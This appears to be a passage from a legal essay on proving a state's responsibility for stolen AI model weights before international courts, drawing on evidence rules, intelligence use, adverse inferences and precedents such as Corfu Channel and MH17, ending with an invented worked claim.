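Rule 70 did the most to get intelligence into court. If a state gave prosecutors information only to help them find new evidence, they could not reveal it without the state's consent. If the state let them use it at trial, they had to show it to the accused first, but the judges could not order the state to hand over more. In the Srebrenica trials, prosecutors used American aerial photographs of disturbed ground under the rule without explaining how the United States had taken them. The judges could still exclude evidence if using it would make the trial unfair.

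The same rule covered Wesley Clark's testimony against Milošević, which the ICJ later cited in Bosnia's case against Serbia. American officials sat in the courtroom, and the US government could ask for cuts before the transcript became public. The criminal tribunal's protections therefore led to a public record that another state could use. No international tribunal is likely to try someone for stealing AI weights, but a national court might, and a claimant could use its record in the same way.

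Article 72 relies more on negotiation. The state, the prosecutor, the defence and the judges try to find another source, narrow the request, or agree on redactions, a closed hearing or even a hearing without one of the parties. This process suits a court that wants information from a state that is not on trial. A claimant with an intercept has a different problem, because it wants to use its secret against the only other party to the case.

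The WTO arrangements have the strictest physical security. In the dispute over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, approved people could read the most sensitive material only at secure sites, on computers without a network connection. These rules were mainly meant to keep the material from competitors and the public. Approved representatives of the opposing government could still read it, so the same arrangement would not protect an intelligence agent in a weights case. It could work well for a developer's logs and network diagrams, which a claimant's experts need to read but nobody should publish.

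Among these courts, only the EU General Court may base a judgment on security information that the other party has not seen, and it must take into account that the party could not comment on it. EU members have accepted that court's authority in advance. Persuading rival powers to accept such a rule at The Hague would be much harder.

### Accusing a state without showing the evidence

The United States withdrew from Nicaragua's case against it in January 1985, after the ICJ ruled in November 1984 that it could hear the case. It said that much of its evidence was sensitive intelligence, which it would not risk presenting in public or before a court with two judges from Warsaw Pact countries. That September, the State Department instead published its accusations against Nicaragua in a report called *Revolution Beyond Our Borders*.

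The Court agreed to make limited use of the report, although nobody had formally submitted it (para. 73). The American argument still failed because the judges were not satisfied that Nicaragua's government was responsible for the arms traffic. The intelligence might have convinced them, but a government that withholds its best evidence has little ground to complain if the judges decide the case on the rest. In a case about AI weights, the state withholding evidence would also carry most of the burden of proof.

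### MH17 and the missing satellite images

The proceedings over Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 show how much can be proved without secret evidence. On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed the airliner over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. John Kerry, then the American secretary of state, said within days that the United States had imagery of the launch, but the United States never published it.

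The Dutch investigators, who worked in a joint team with Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine, found a partial way round this. American officials let Dutch military intelligence and a Dutch counter-terrorism prosecutor see the secret data. The two then wrote an official report that could go into the criminal file, and the Americans supplied a memorandum concluding that the missile came from a site about six kilometres south of the town of Snizhne. The report is stronger evidence than an ordinary summary because people outside the agency that collected the intelligence had examined it. But the judges still had to trust people they could not properly question about what they had seen.

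Other evidence came from Ukraine's security service, which provided intercepted phone calls between separatists. Members of the public had photographed and filmed the launcher as a lorry carried it by road, and investigators, including the open-source group Bellingcat, worked out where and when the images were taken. The evidence also included phone-mast records, witnesses and the marks of a launch in a field near Pervomaiskyi. In November 2022 a court in The Hague convicted three men in their absence and acquitted a fourth.

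That work then supported claims against Russia itself. On 12 May 2025 the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, found that Russia had broken its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. This was the Council's first decision on the merits of a dispute between states. Russia had withdrawn from the proceedings the year before, and in September 2025 it appealed to the ICJ. On 9 July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible. The court did not need to decide whether a Russian soldier or a separatist had fired the missile, because Russia was responsible for the actions of both.

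The intercepted calls were intelligence too, but Ukraine could release them without revealing much about its methods, because everyone knew that its security service could listen to ordinary mobile phones on a Ukrainian network. Releasing the American imagery, however, might have revealed what a secret satellite could see. A claimant in a weights case should look for intelligence it can release without exposing secret methods, such as records from a rented server that its police could have obtained with a warrant.

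An investigation into stolen AI weights will probably find less public evidence than the MH17 investigators did. Dozens of people saw the missile launcher on the road, but nobody passing a data centre can see a file being copied. The MH17 example also helps mainly with proving what happened and who was behind it. It is less useful for proving that an official knew about a developer's weak defences, because bystanders will not have recorded that.

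### The September 2026 advisory

A recent American accusation about AI comes closer to what a claimant would have to prove. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which accuses six Chinese firms of distillation but does not allege that they took weights. It also makes a claim about what the Chinese government knew. The summary says the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", and the section on attribution says the Chinese AI sector turned to distillation "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government".

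Neither passage gives a reason, and the agencies do not identify an official, ministry, date or document. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that they alleged awareness rather than direction, and hedged even the claim of awareness. The agencies may have had an intercept, or they may simply have reasoned that Beijing must notice what its leading AI companies do. A reader cannot tell which, and the difference would matter enormously in court. Reasoning from what Beijing must notice is close to presuming that a state knows about an act merely because it controls the territory where the act occurred, which the ICJ has refused to do since 1949.

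The word "likely" is also a problem, because on the standard scale used by American intelligence analysts it means a probability of roughly 55 to 80%. If the agencies meant it in that sense, their assessment might satisfy a balance of probabilities but would fall short of the high level of certainty that the ICJ required to prove that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide.

The agencies were much more specific about the companies. They describe in general terms how Chinese firms disguised their requests, and they list American models that each firm allegedly used and abilities it wanted to copy. This detail helps an accuser, but the accused can also check it. The advisory dates DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet the models it says DeepSeek distilled include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic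 released that September. There may be a harmless explanation, such as loose dating or a later version of V3. A respondent's lawyers would still start by asking about the dates, and the agencies could hardly answer without disclosing material from their files.

Much of the evidence about the firms need not be secret. Just Security describes campaigns disclosed in February 2026 that relied on fraudulent accounts, which developers can see in their own records. The developers know far less about Beijing's role. According to Fox News, Anthropic said when it made its own accusation that it had no evidence of direct coordination by the Chinese government. A government can know about something without coordinating it, so Anthropic's statement does not contradict the agencies' claim about what Beijing knew, but it leaves that claim without public support from the company.

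China answered in general terms. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's AI to technological self-reliance and did not address the allegations against each company. *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (相, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a normal technical and commercial matter. Stan's criticism that Mao did not address the allegations is fair where the advisory gives details, but the advisory gives none about what the Chinese government itself knew, so China had nothing specific to rebut on that point.

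At the ICJ, China would have to do more, because Article 49 of the Rules requires a respondent's first full written answer to admit or deny the facts that the claimant states. But China could answer a vague allegation with a vague denial, so the claimant would gain from this rule only if it had alleged something as definite as a meeting or a letter.

The White House had been even vaguer in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused China of these campaigns in a memo to agency heads. According to PC Gamer, he wrote that the government "has information indicating" that the campaigns were happening. A court could conclude from that phrase only that Kratsios believes there is evidence.

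Agencies can publish more when the subject is ordinary hacking. A month after the distillation advisory, ten agencies from seven countries, including the FBI, CISA, NSA and NCSC-UK, issued *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026). It runs to 58 pages and comes with downloadable indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations search their own networks for the same intruders. If a bank in a neutral country finds those traces, it has evidence that does not depend on trusting the NSA. A claimant could publish similar traces of the attacker who took the weights. They would help prove the intrusion, but not the link to a government, and still less what a different government knew about a developer's defences.

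### Whether a state must publish its evidence

Governments disagree about whether they must give the public any evidence when they accuse another state of a cyber operation. In 2016 Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said international law did not oblige a state to reveal its evidence before responding to an attack. The British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, took the same view in 2018, and France did so in 2019.

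A UN expert group agreed in 2015 that accusations against states "should be substantiated". Russia sponsored a General Assembly resolution in 2018 that repeated this, and China has also called for sufficient proof. The wording is closer to a recommendation than a legal duty, and it does not specify whether the accuser should substantiate the charge to everyone, to the accused state or only to itself.

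The American and British position is of little help to a claimant, because it concerns what a state must publish before it makes an accusation or takes countermeasures. In court, the state has to prove its case, even if it was free to withhold evidence when it made the accusation publicly. This may be uncomfortable for governments that are used to relying on their intelligence agencies' reputation when they accuse others.

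### When the evidence came from a break-in

Some claimants will have obtained good evidence unlawfully, as Britain did in 1946. After the explosions in the Corfu Channel, Britain told Albania that it would sweep the strait for mines. Albania objected, but the Royal Navy carried out the sweep, Operation Retail, on 12 and 13 November, with an aircraft carrier and cruisers standing by. A French officer observed on the second day, and two mines went to Malta for examination.

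Britain's main defence was that it had to secure the *corpora delicti*, the physical evidence of the crime, before the minelayers or Albania could remove it. *The Corfu Channel Case* records that the judges rejected this argument, whether based on a right to intervene in another state to collect evidence or on self-help. They said a right to intervene would be "reserved for the most powerful States" and might easily pervert international justice. They unanimously declared that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty. They considered this declaration a sufficient remedy, and treated Albania's failure to carry out its duties after the explosions as an extenuating circumstance.

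The judges nevertheless relied on the mines as evidence. The sweep had revealed what type they were, where they were and how recently they had been laid, and without those facts the Court would have found it very hard to rule against Albania. The judges did not discuss whether to exclude this evidence. The judgment is a fairly weak precedent for the ICJ accepting unlawfully obtained evidence, though it is often cited as one, because the judges never explained why they accepted it.

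Evidence and spying also came before the Court in *Timor-Leste v. Australia*. Timor-Leste had started an arbitration over an oil and gas treaty, alleging that Australian agents had bugged its government's offices during the negotiations in 2004. In December 2013 Australian officers raided the Canberra office of one of Timor-Leste's lawyers and seized documents and data. In March 2014 the ICJ ordered Australia to keep the material sealed and not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. Australia returned the documents in 2015 and Timor-Leste dropped the case, so the Court never decided whether either side could have used what it had taken. The order suggests that the Court would be unlikely to tolerate a claimant spying on the respondent's legal team.

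Arbitral tribunals have looked at the question more directly. In *Methanex v. United States*, a Canadian company challenged California's ban on a petrol additive and offered documents that people working for it had taken from a lobbyist's rubbish. The tribunal found in 2005 that these people had trespassed repeatedly to get the documents, and excluded them because a party owes its opponent good faith. It also thought the documents would have made little difference to the result, so the ruling leaves open whether it would have excluded evidence that could have decided the case.

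Tribunals have been more lenient when a third party leaked the documents. In *Caratube v. Kazakhstan*, hackers had put many government files online. In 2015 the tribunal admitted those that were already public, except the ones protected by legal privilege. In *ConocoPhillips v. Venezuela*, the arbitrators had found that Venezuela did not negotiate in good faith over compensation for seized oil projects. Venezuela asked them to reconsider, relying on American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks. The majority held in 2014 that it had no power to reopen the decision. Georges Abi-Saab dissented strongly. He thought the cables showed that the tribunal had been misled, and he did not think it could simply ignore them.

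These decisions do not bind the ICJ, but they suggest that it matters who stole the evidence. If unknown hackers post a regulator's emails about a developer, a claimant has a decent chance of using them if it can show that nobody has altered them. If the claimant's own agents stole the emails, the judges might still read them, as they did with the mines Britain swept from Albanian waters, but they would also have to deal with the theft as a second wrong.

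### If the claimant hacked the developer

A claimant could try to prove that a developer's security was weak by breaking into it. Its agents could copy a harmless file stored beside the weights, record every step and present the result to the Court. This would be very strong evidence of the weakness, but by presenting it the claimant would admit its own wrongdoing.

The respondent could reply with a counterclaim, which the ICJ allows if it falls within the Court's jurisdiction and is directly connected with the original claim. A break-in that supplied the claimant's main evidence would probably be connected closely enough, though the state's consent to jurisdiction might not cover it. The respondent could cite Operation Retail as precedent that a state may not collect evidence on another's territory against its will.

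The counterclaim is less certain to succeed than in 1949, because British warships were physically in Albanian waters and a hacker need not leave home. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* concludes that peacetime spying is not unlawful in itself, although the way a state does it may be. France considers that a state's unauthorised entry into French computer systems may violate its sovereignty. Britain has denied that a separate rule of sovereignty for cyberspace makes such an entry unlawful on its own. A claimant that agrees with Britain has a defence to the counterclaim, but its position would look awkward, because it would be asking the Court to read a demanding duty of prevention into general international law while denying that the same law prohibits its own intrusion.

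Even if a court only declared that the claimant had acted unlawfully, as in the declaration Albania won, the ruling could harm the claimant politically, and its officers might face criminal charges in the respondent's courts. The claimant would do better to find someone with permission to test the developer's security. Hacktron's researchers broke into OpenAI under a bug-hunting programme, and their account raises none of these problems. But a developer running such a programme chooses which systems outsiders may attack, and could leave out the servers that hold its weights.

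## When a state withholds documents or stays silent

A claimant that cannot get evidence from spies, leaks or public sources has to ask the respondent for it. The ICJ can, under Article 49 of its Statute, request evidence from a party's agent, who represents the state in the case, even before the hearings begin. If the agent refuses, Article 49 provides only for the Court to take formal note of the refusal. It does not specify whether the judges may also draw an adverse inference, which is a conclusion against a party because it withheld evidence or refused to explain.

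The judges therefore have to decide how much weight to give a refusal. They could ignore it, trust the rest of that party's account less, or even conclude that the document would have confirmed what the other side alleges. In the two best-known cases, they came close to ignoring it.

### The orders Britain would not produce

In the Corfu Channel case, Albania claimed that the British squadron's passage on 22 October 1946 was not innocent, meaning it threatened Albania's security. A naval report among Britain's own exhibits made this look plausible. It described the ships making the most of their chance to study Albanian defences at close range, and it referred to orders called XCU, short for "exercise Corfu". Albania asked for the orders, and in December 1948 the Court requested them under Article 49.

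Britain refused to produce the orders, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses declined to answer questions about them. The Court held that it could not draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the actual events supported. It found the passage innocent, noting that the ships had sailed with their guns in the normal position and that the cruisers did not fire even after two destroyers had struck mines.

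In the same judgment, the Court drew damaging conclusions from Albania's silence about the minefield. The two rulings can just about be reconciled, because Albania's silence fitted the other evidence against it, whereas Albania wanted the Court to infer hostile British intentions that the ships' visible conduct did not show. Beckett, the British agent, had argued for roughly this limit, that any inference must be consistent with the rest of the evidence.

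### What Carty found in the archives

Britain later released the orders to its National Archives. Anthony Carty of the University of Westminster described the orders and the British government's long argument about them in a 2004 article, *The Corfu Channel Case*.

The orders forbade the ships to fire first. But the navy had selected targets on the coast, arranged for aircraft to direct the guns, and considered a bombardment that might last an hour or more. The orders also showed that Britain had photographed the defences at Saranda from the air, although it had told the UN Security Council that there were no such flights. In October 1948 Beckett told the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, that the papers gave the impression, which he said was true, that the main purpose was to see whether the Albanians would fire again and "to give them a plastering if they did".

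The orders contained some genuine secrets, such as radio frequencies and a plan to disguise the preparations as gunnery practice. But in January 1949 the Admiralty itself advised that these secrets were not serious enough to keep the orders from the judges, provided that nobody else saw them. Another option was to hand over a censored copy. Beckett noted that the secret passages were very short, and proposed enlarging the blanks so that the passages would look longer.

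The ministers and lawyers were mainly worried about losing. Sir Hartley Shawcross, the attorney general, at first favoured disclosure because a refusal might look even more sinister than the orders. He then decided that disclosure would probably cost Britain its damages. Those at a meeting on 5 January predicted that the judges would not infer anything seriously damaging from a refusal. Sir Frank Soskice, the solicitor general, preferred the risk of refusing to the "certain harm of disclosure", although he warned that if the orders ever came out, people might call a British victory virtually a fraud. The lord chancellor, Lord Jowitt, said that in "pure honesty" the Court should have the orders. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, decided on 12 January to withhold them.

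The prediction was right. In his final report on the case, Beckett noted that the Court had not criticised Britain for withholding the orders. Carty thinks Beckett's closing speech misled the judges about what the orders probably contained.

It is less clear that the orders would have changed the result. The Court accepted that a passage could be innocent even if its purpose was to test Albania's attitude, and an order to shoot back is not an order to attack. But the plans for a long bombardment might have persuaded some judges that Britain intended to punish Albania as well as defend its ships, and the judges should have been able to decide that for themselves.

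The episode is a strong argument against the Court's restraint. British officials decided that refusing to produce the document would be less damaging than producing it, because they expected the judges to infer so little from a refusal. A government advised by competent lawyers would make the same calculation about an embarrassing inspection report. The truth may also emerge too late to help, because Article 61 of the Statute bars any request to revise a judgment more than ten years after the Court gives it. Carty's article appeared 55 years after the judgment.

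### Serbia's blacked-out minutes

Bosnia had a similar problem in its case against Serbia. It wanted the minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, the body through which Yugoslavia's leaders controlled the army. Serbia had given them to the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia for the trial of Slobodan Milošević, but the tribunal let Serbia black out parts of the public version. Bosnia asked the ICJ to obtain full copies. Serbia objected that the blacked-out parts were military secrets and matters of national security.

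The Court refused Bosnia's request, as it explained in paragraphs 205 and 206 of the 2007 judgment. It observed that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the tribunal's records. It also noted Bosnia's suggestion that the Court was free to draw its own conclusions, but it did not state any. Because the Court never called on Serbia to produce the minutes, it had no refusal to note under Article 49.

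The Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh of Jordan, criticised this in his dissent. He thought the full minutes could reasonably have been expected to help answer the central questions of what Serbia's leaders intended and whether Serbia was responsible for the killings. If Serbia would not produce them, he would have shifted the burden of proof or drawn inferences more freely. Instead, Bosnia had to provide fully conclusive proof of its main accusation without the documents or any benefit from their absence.

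The Court's reason does seem weak, because a large quantity of evidence about events in Bosnia does not replace a record of what the leaders said to each other in Belgrade. In April 2007 Marlise Simons reported in The New York Times that Serbia had sought secrecy at the tribunal partly to keep the full minutes out of Bosnia's case. If so, Serbia's claim of national security was again based partly on its fear of losing.

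The Court's approach was partly defensible, though, because it could not have forced Serbia to comply, and it would have been rash to infer an intention to commit genocide from passages that none of its judges had read. The tribunal later quoted the minutes at length in its 2011 trial judgment on Momčilo Perišić, a former chief of the Yugoslav army. The minutes documented Belgrade's support for the Bosnian Serb army, much of which the ICJ had already accepted on other evidence. It would have been much safer for the Court to infer that Serbia knew more about the danger at Srebrenica than it admitted, and a claimant in a weights case would need a similar inference.

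### Myanmar's refusal to co-operate

In *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, the ICJ gave "Myanmar's non-co-operation" its own heading (paragraphs 128 to 131) in the part of the judgment on the weight of evidence.

At the hearings on 27 January, The Gambia's counsel said that Myanmar's military had deliberately destroyed evidence to hide the scale of the killings, according to The Standard's *Gambia accuses Myanmar of hiding genocide evidence* (2026). Adnan recounts The Gambia's argument that Myanmar was relying on gaps in the evidence caused by its own refusal to co-operate. Adnan also argues for drawing adverse inferences from obstruction.

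Under the separate heading, the Court goes a little further than in the earlier cases by treating a state's whole attitude to investigators as relevant to the evidence, not only its refusal to produce a particular document. But citing those four paragraphs as a new rule that silence proves an allegation would be risky, since the Court mostly kept to its old positions on evidence.

Myanmar's obstruction also did not keep outside evidence from the judges. The UN Fact-Finding Mission, which Myanmar had shut out, required only "reasonable grounds to believe" its findings. The Court said this standard called for some caution, but according to Milanovic, it found the mission's methods rigorous and its work on the whole more credible than similar sources in earlier cases. A respondent that keeps inspectors out may therefore leave the judges with only its critics' account.

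The clearest advance is the Court's recent finding, reported by the IIMM, that Myanmar violated a January 2020 order to preserve evidence relevant to the case. Because the breach is a wrong in itself, The Gambia did not have to persuade the judges to infer what the lost evidence contained.

A state bringing a claim over AI weights could ask for a similar order when it files its case, covering the developer's access logs, backups and correspondence with the regulator. It would have to show that its rights are at least plausible and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm to them. If the developer deletes its logs every 90 days, the urgency would be easy to explain. Plausibility would be harder to show, because states still dispute whether a duty to secure AI weights exists.

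### Courts that expect more

The European Court of Human Rights is stricter because Article 38 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to provide the facilities the court needs to examine a case. A state that refuses to hand over a document can therefore breach the Convention even if the applicant loses on everything else.

In *Janowiec v. Russia* (2013), relatives of Polish prisoners whom Soviet forces had murdered in 1940 complained to the European Court of Human Rights about Russia's investigation, which had ended in 2004. Russia had classified its decision to close the investigation as secret and therefore refused to give the court a copy. The court required reasonable and solid grounds for the secrecy, beyond the classification itself, and pointed out that Russia could have removed sensitive passages or supplied a summary. It found a breach of Article 38. The court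 repeated that it may draw inferences from an unexplained refusal, but held that it had no power to examine the relatives' main complaint, about the investigation itself, because the deaths occurred ten years before the Convention existed.

In *El-Masri v. the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2012), inferences did help the applicant win. Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, said that Macedonian agents had held him in a Skopje hotel for 23 days and then handed him to the CIA, which flew him to Afghanistan. The government denied it. Flight records, foreign inquiries and a statement by a former Macedonian interior minister supported his account. Because the government had no satisfactory explanation, the court drew inferences against it and found the account proved beyond reasonable doubt. The government's failure to explain was so damaging because El-Masri already had a good case, and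 a claimant in a weights case with little other evidence should not expect the same result.

The Yugoslavia tribunal dealt with national security more directly. In 1997 Croatia refused to give prosecutors documents for the trial of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. The appeals judges held that a state could not withhold evidence merely by claiming that its security was at stake, since that could defeat the tribunal's purpose. They proposed ways to check such a claim, such as having one judge examine the documents in a closed hearing without the parties. The state could black out irrelevant passages if a senior official explained the reasons under oath. Prosecutors had to identify specific documents, explain their relevance, avoid unduly burdensome requests and allow enough time.

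The Security Council had created the tribunal with the power to issue binding orders, but the tribunal could only report Croatia to the Council, not punish it. Article 49 does not give the ICJ the power to issue such orders, so *Blaškić* is most useful to a claimant as a model for a reasonable request. A respondent that rejects every safeguard in *Blaškić* will find it harder to defend its plea of secrecy.

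### Inspection records and developers' logs

Suppose the claimant asks for the regulator's report on an inspection in March, three months before the theft. The respondent replies that the report would show other thieves how to break in. That is a good reason to withhold a description of defences still in use, but it hardly applies to a flaw that the developer has since fixed, and it does not apply to the date of the inspection or the names of the offices that received the report. The claimant should ask for those details separately.

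A state's refusal to release a report is stronger evidence that the report is damaging if the state would usually release a harmless one. Suppose the judges initially think the report is equally likely to be damaging or harmless, and the government would withhold nine in ten damaging reports. If it would also withhold six in ten harmless ones, because it classifies nearly everything about AI, a refusal raises the probability that this report is damaging only from 50% to 60%. If it would withhold just one in ten harmless reports, the probability rises to 90%. No court would do this calculation, but it shows why a claimant should look for similar reports that the government has published, and why a government with a consistent policy of secrecy has a real defence.

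Trade secrets are a weaker excuse, since a court can protect a company from its competitors without hiding the evidence from the other state's lawyers. In a WTO dispute over aircraft subsidies, Canada withheld financial details of a sale, arguing, among other things, that the panel's confidentiality rules were inadequate. In 1999 the Appellate Body ruled that Canada had to co-operate and that panels may draw adverse inferences from a refusal. It left in place the panel's decision not to draw one, but said it might well have drawn one itself. A developer's logs may reveal staff names and the layout of its network, so they deserve some protection, which secure reading sites like those in the Airbus and Boeing dispute could provide.

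The government may also not have the logs. Article 49 applies to the parties, so a private company's refusal does not automatically count as the state's. The claimant would have to show that the respondent could obtain the logs under its own law and chose not to. If the law gives the regulator no power to obtain them, the claimant can criticise the law but has no basis for saying that the government is hiding what the logs contain.

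Even a strong inference should not go beyond what the missing document would have shown. If the judges conclude that the March report described weak access controls, they may also conclude that the regulator knew of them, but not that the thief used that weakness or that an order to fix it would have worked in time. The claimant should therefore state exactly what it wants the Court to infer and show what other evidence supports that inference.

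### Refusing, not investigating and not knowing

A respondent may stay silent for different reasons, and a claimant that doesn't distinguish between them will probably ask for the wrong inference.

A state's refusal to produce a document can support an inference about what the document contains. The claimant first has to show that the document exists, perhaps by pointing to an index, a reference in another letter or an official's remark to parliament. Routine deletion before anyone knew of a dispute reveals little, but a state would find it very hard to explain deleting logs the week after a foreign government asked for them.

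**Failing to investigate** can suggest that a government already knew of the danger. Albania's failure to open an inquiry helped to convince the Court that it knew of the minefield. A government that hears of a stolen model and asks the developer nothing may likewise already know the answers, but it may also be overstretched or not believe the report. An inquiry would have come after the theft, so its absence is only indirect evidence of what officials knew beforehand.

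A state's failure to investigate is sometimes a separate breach. The ICJ discussed a duty to investigate in paragraphs 511 to 516 of its Myanmar judgment, as part of the obligation to punish genocide, and ordered Myanmar to investigate suspects. No treaty contains an equivalent duty to investigate the theft of AI weights.

**If the state never collected the information**, an adverse inference makes no sense, because there is no document whose contents the judges could infer. But the absence of records may itself be evidence of poor oversight, for example if the government knew that a company on its territory held a dangerous model and never asked who could copy the weights. This supports a claim that the state should have known of the danger, but makes it harder to prove that it actually knew. A respondent might accept the risk of the first claim if it expects the Court to reject constructive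 knowledge or to find that it had no duty to ask.

Respondents will prefer not to say which of these applies to them. "We cannot comment on the security of AI developers" could conceal a damning report, a dropped inquiry or a lack of any records. Article 49 covers explanations as well as documents, so the claimant can ask the Court to question the respondent's agent about whether any official inspected this developer, or asked it in writing how it protected its weights, between the date of the warning and the date of the theft. A yes or no would be of almost no use to thieves. If the answer is no, the claimant has an admission from the state's own representative, and if it is yes, the claimant knows that records should exist and can request them by date. The Court may decline to put the question, as it declined to request the Serbian minutes, but it would find it hard to justify refusing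 on the ground that the claimant already had plenty of other evidence.

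## A worked claim with three sets of evidence

The following case is invented, including State A, State B, the developer and the thieves. B has a law that makes AI developers report serious security incidents and lets a ministry inspect them and order repairs. The ministry has inspected two other developers but never this one, although its newest model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Everything happens within a year:

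- **January.** A contractor stops working for the developer, but the contractor's account can still read the storage system that holds the weights.
- **March.** A newspaper in B quotes an unnamed person who says the ministry has heard that the developer controls access to its weights badly.
- **April.** An auditor tells a conference that she raised concerns about the developer with B's government.
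- **May.** The ministry advertises for an inspector with experience of protecting model weights.
- **18 June.** A criminal group that has bought the contractor's password copies the weights. The developer does not notice, so it reports nothing.
- **September.** The group uses the model to attack nine hospitals in A, which send ambulances elsewhere and cancel operations.
- **October.** A's police seize the group's server and publish what they found on it, including the weights and the prompts the group used to plan the attacks. The developer confirms that the files are its own, and says the group had tried four other ways in and failed.

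A sues B for failing to prevent the theft. This example assumes that the court has jurisdiction and requires convincing evidence, and that B owed A due diligence over the weights. A real respondent would contest the last assumption, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) supports it, arguing that the right to life requires a state to address threats to people abroad from AI developed on its territory.

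A's lawyers have one of three files. File one contains only the public evidence above. File two adds a diplomatic warning that B acknowledged. File three contains the public evidence and a summary of secret intelligence, but not the warning.

### File one: public evidence only

The theft is easy to prove. The developer has admitted losing the weights, even though the admission did some harm to its reputation, and the police found the same files on the group's server.

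A can also prove B's inaction, because the ministry publishes a list of its inspections and the developer is not on it. But B did not have to inspect every developer, so its failure to inspect this one is a breach only if it knew, or should have known, of a serious risk there.

B would say that the newspaper had one anonymous source, that the auditor was looking for clients and never said whom she told, and that the ministry wanted the new inspector to cover other companies. On constructive knowledge, B would add that its law relied on developers' reports, that this developer had sent none, and that the ministry had sensibly started with the two largest companies. A could reply that a ministry with the power to inspect should at least have telephoned the developer after reading the article. A has a respectable argument that B should have known, but a poor one that B did know.

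The harm is real, but its extent may be hard to establish. Associated Press' *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026) reports that a cyberattack in late October 2026 made the University of New Mexico Health System send ambulances to other hospitals and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics. The attackers said they had got into 36,000 systems and patient data. The health system said they had reached only end-user devices, not its core servers, according to EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026). A would need the hospitals' records and a forensic report, since criminals may exaggerate what they did.

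Linking that harm to B is harder, because even a diligent ministry might have scheduled its first inspection of this developer for July, after the theft. With file one, A would therefore struggle to win compensation even if the court found a breach.

### What the three public facts are worth

A's case for actual knowledge rests on the article, the auditor's remark and the job advertisement. Some invented numbers illustrate how such facts combine and how they can mislead.

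Suppose that, before considering them, a judge puts the odds that B's government knew of the weakness at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Each fact then multiplies the odds by the number of times likelier it is if the government knew than if it did not. Say the article is 3 times likelier, the auditor's remark 4 times and the advertisement twice. If the facts are independent:

1/4 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 6

The odds are now 6 to 1 that the government knew, or about 86%.

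But suppose the newspaper's unnamed source was the auditor. The article then only repeats what she said, and the judge should leave out its factor of 3:

1/4 × 4 × 2 = 2

The odds fall to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%, and would stay there if ten more newspapers copied the story. The single-source rule that the International Court of Justice (1986) stated in Nicaragua's case follows the same logic. Evidence can also overlap only partly. If the journalist had spoken to the auditor but also seen an internal email, the article might still multiply the odds by 1.5, to 3 to 1, or 75%.

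All three facts are more likely if the government knew, which is why they count as evidence and why they will tend to occur together. To be independent in the sense used here, they must have no other connection, such as a shared source. The two bodies of evidence in *The Corfu Channel Case* were independent in this sense because a mistake about what a look-out could see at night would not have changed the wording of Albania's telegrams.

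These figures are illustrative, and courts do not calculate this way. Nobody can measure how much more likely a newspaper article is when a ministry knows something. The starting odds are also a guess, and starting from 1 to 9, the same three independent facts would give only about a 73% chance that B knew. Even 86% leaves one chance in seven that B did not know, which is hard to reconcile with the Corfu Channel requirement that inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

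### File two: a warning that B acknowledged

In file two, A also has a diplomatic note it delivered to B's foreign ministry on 3 April, with a copy to the ministry that supervises developers. In the note, A named the developer and the model, explained that a former contractor's account still had read access to the weights, and asked B to have the account closed within 14 days. B acknowledged the note on 5 April and did nothing else.

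The acknowledgement settles most of the argument about knowledge. B can still say that it knew only of an allegation and did not believe it, but that is a poor excuse for a government that never checked a specific warning. If B says that an official telephoned the developer, B has to prove that the call took place.

A can now also prove that B failed to act. B had 74 days between its acknowledgement and the theft, whereas Albania had less than two hours to warn the British ships. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice (2007) held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide if it had means to act and manifestly refrained from using them. If the same test applies to weights, B would very probably be in breach.

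File two also improves A's chances of compensation, because it links B's failure to the route the thieves took. Closing the account would have blocked that route, and the group had already failed with four others. B would answer that the group could have bought another password. That is possible, but no evidence suggests that another was for sale.

B's better answers are about the amount. It would say that criminals attacked hospitals long before anyone stole this model, so the group might have done some of the damage without it. The prompts on the server would help A show which flaws the group found with the model. B would also ask why A did not warn its own hospitals in April. A could reply that it did not know who would steal the model or whom they would attack.

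### File three: an intelligence summary

In file three there was no diplomatic note. A has the public evidence and one paragraph from its intelligence service reporting that in late April officials at B's ministry discussed weaknesses in how the developer controlled access to its weights. A will not identify the source or reveal whether it was an intercepted call, a document or an agent.

If the paragraph is true, it is in one respect better evidence than the note. The note shows that B received a warning, while the paragraph shows that the responsible officials had taken in the problem and talked about it. But B has several ways to attack it:

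1. **No such discussion took place.** B's minister could swear to this. In Nicaragua's case, the International Court of Justice treated ministers' evidence in favour of their own governments with "great reserve", so the denial might not count for much. But A's paragraph also comes from a government that wants to win.
2. **The discussion was about something else.** The officials may have been talking about developers in general, or about the new inspector's duties. The court could ask Klamberg's two questions, whether any evidence supports this explanation and whether it excludes knowledge. B could produce minutes if they helped. If B admits that the meeting took place, the court can hold it to that admission even if it rejects the rest of B's account.
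3. **The source was unreliable.** A cannot answer this without revealing something about the source.

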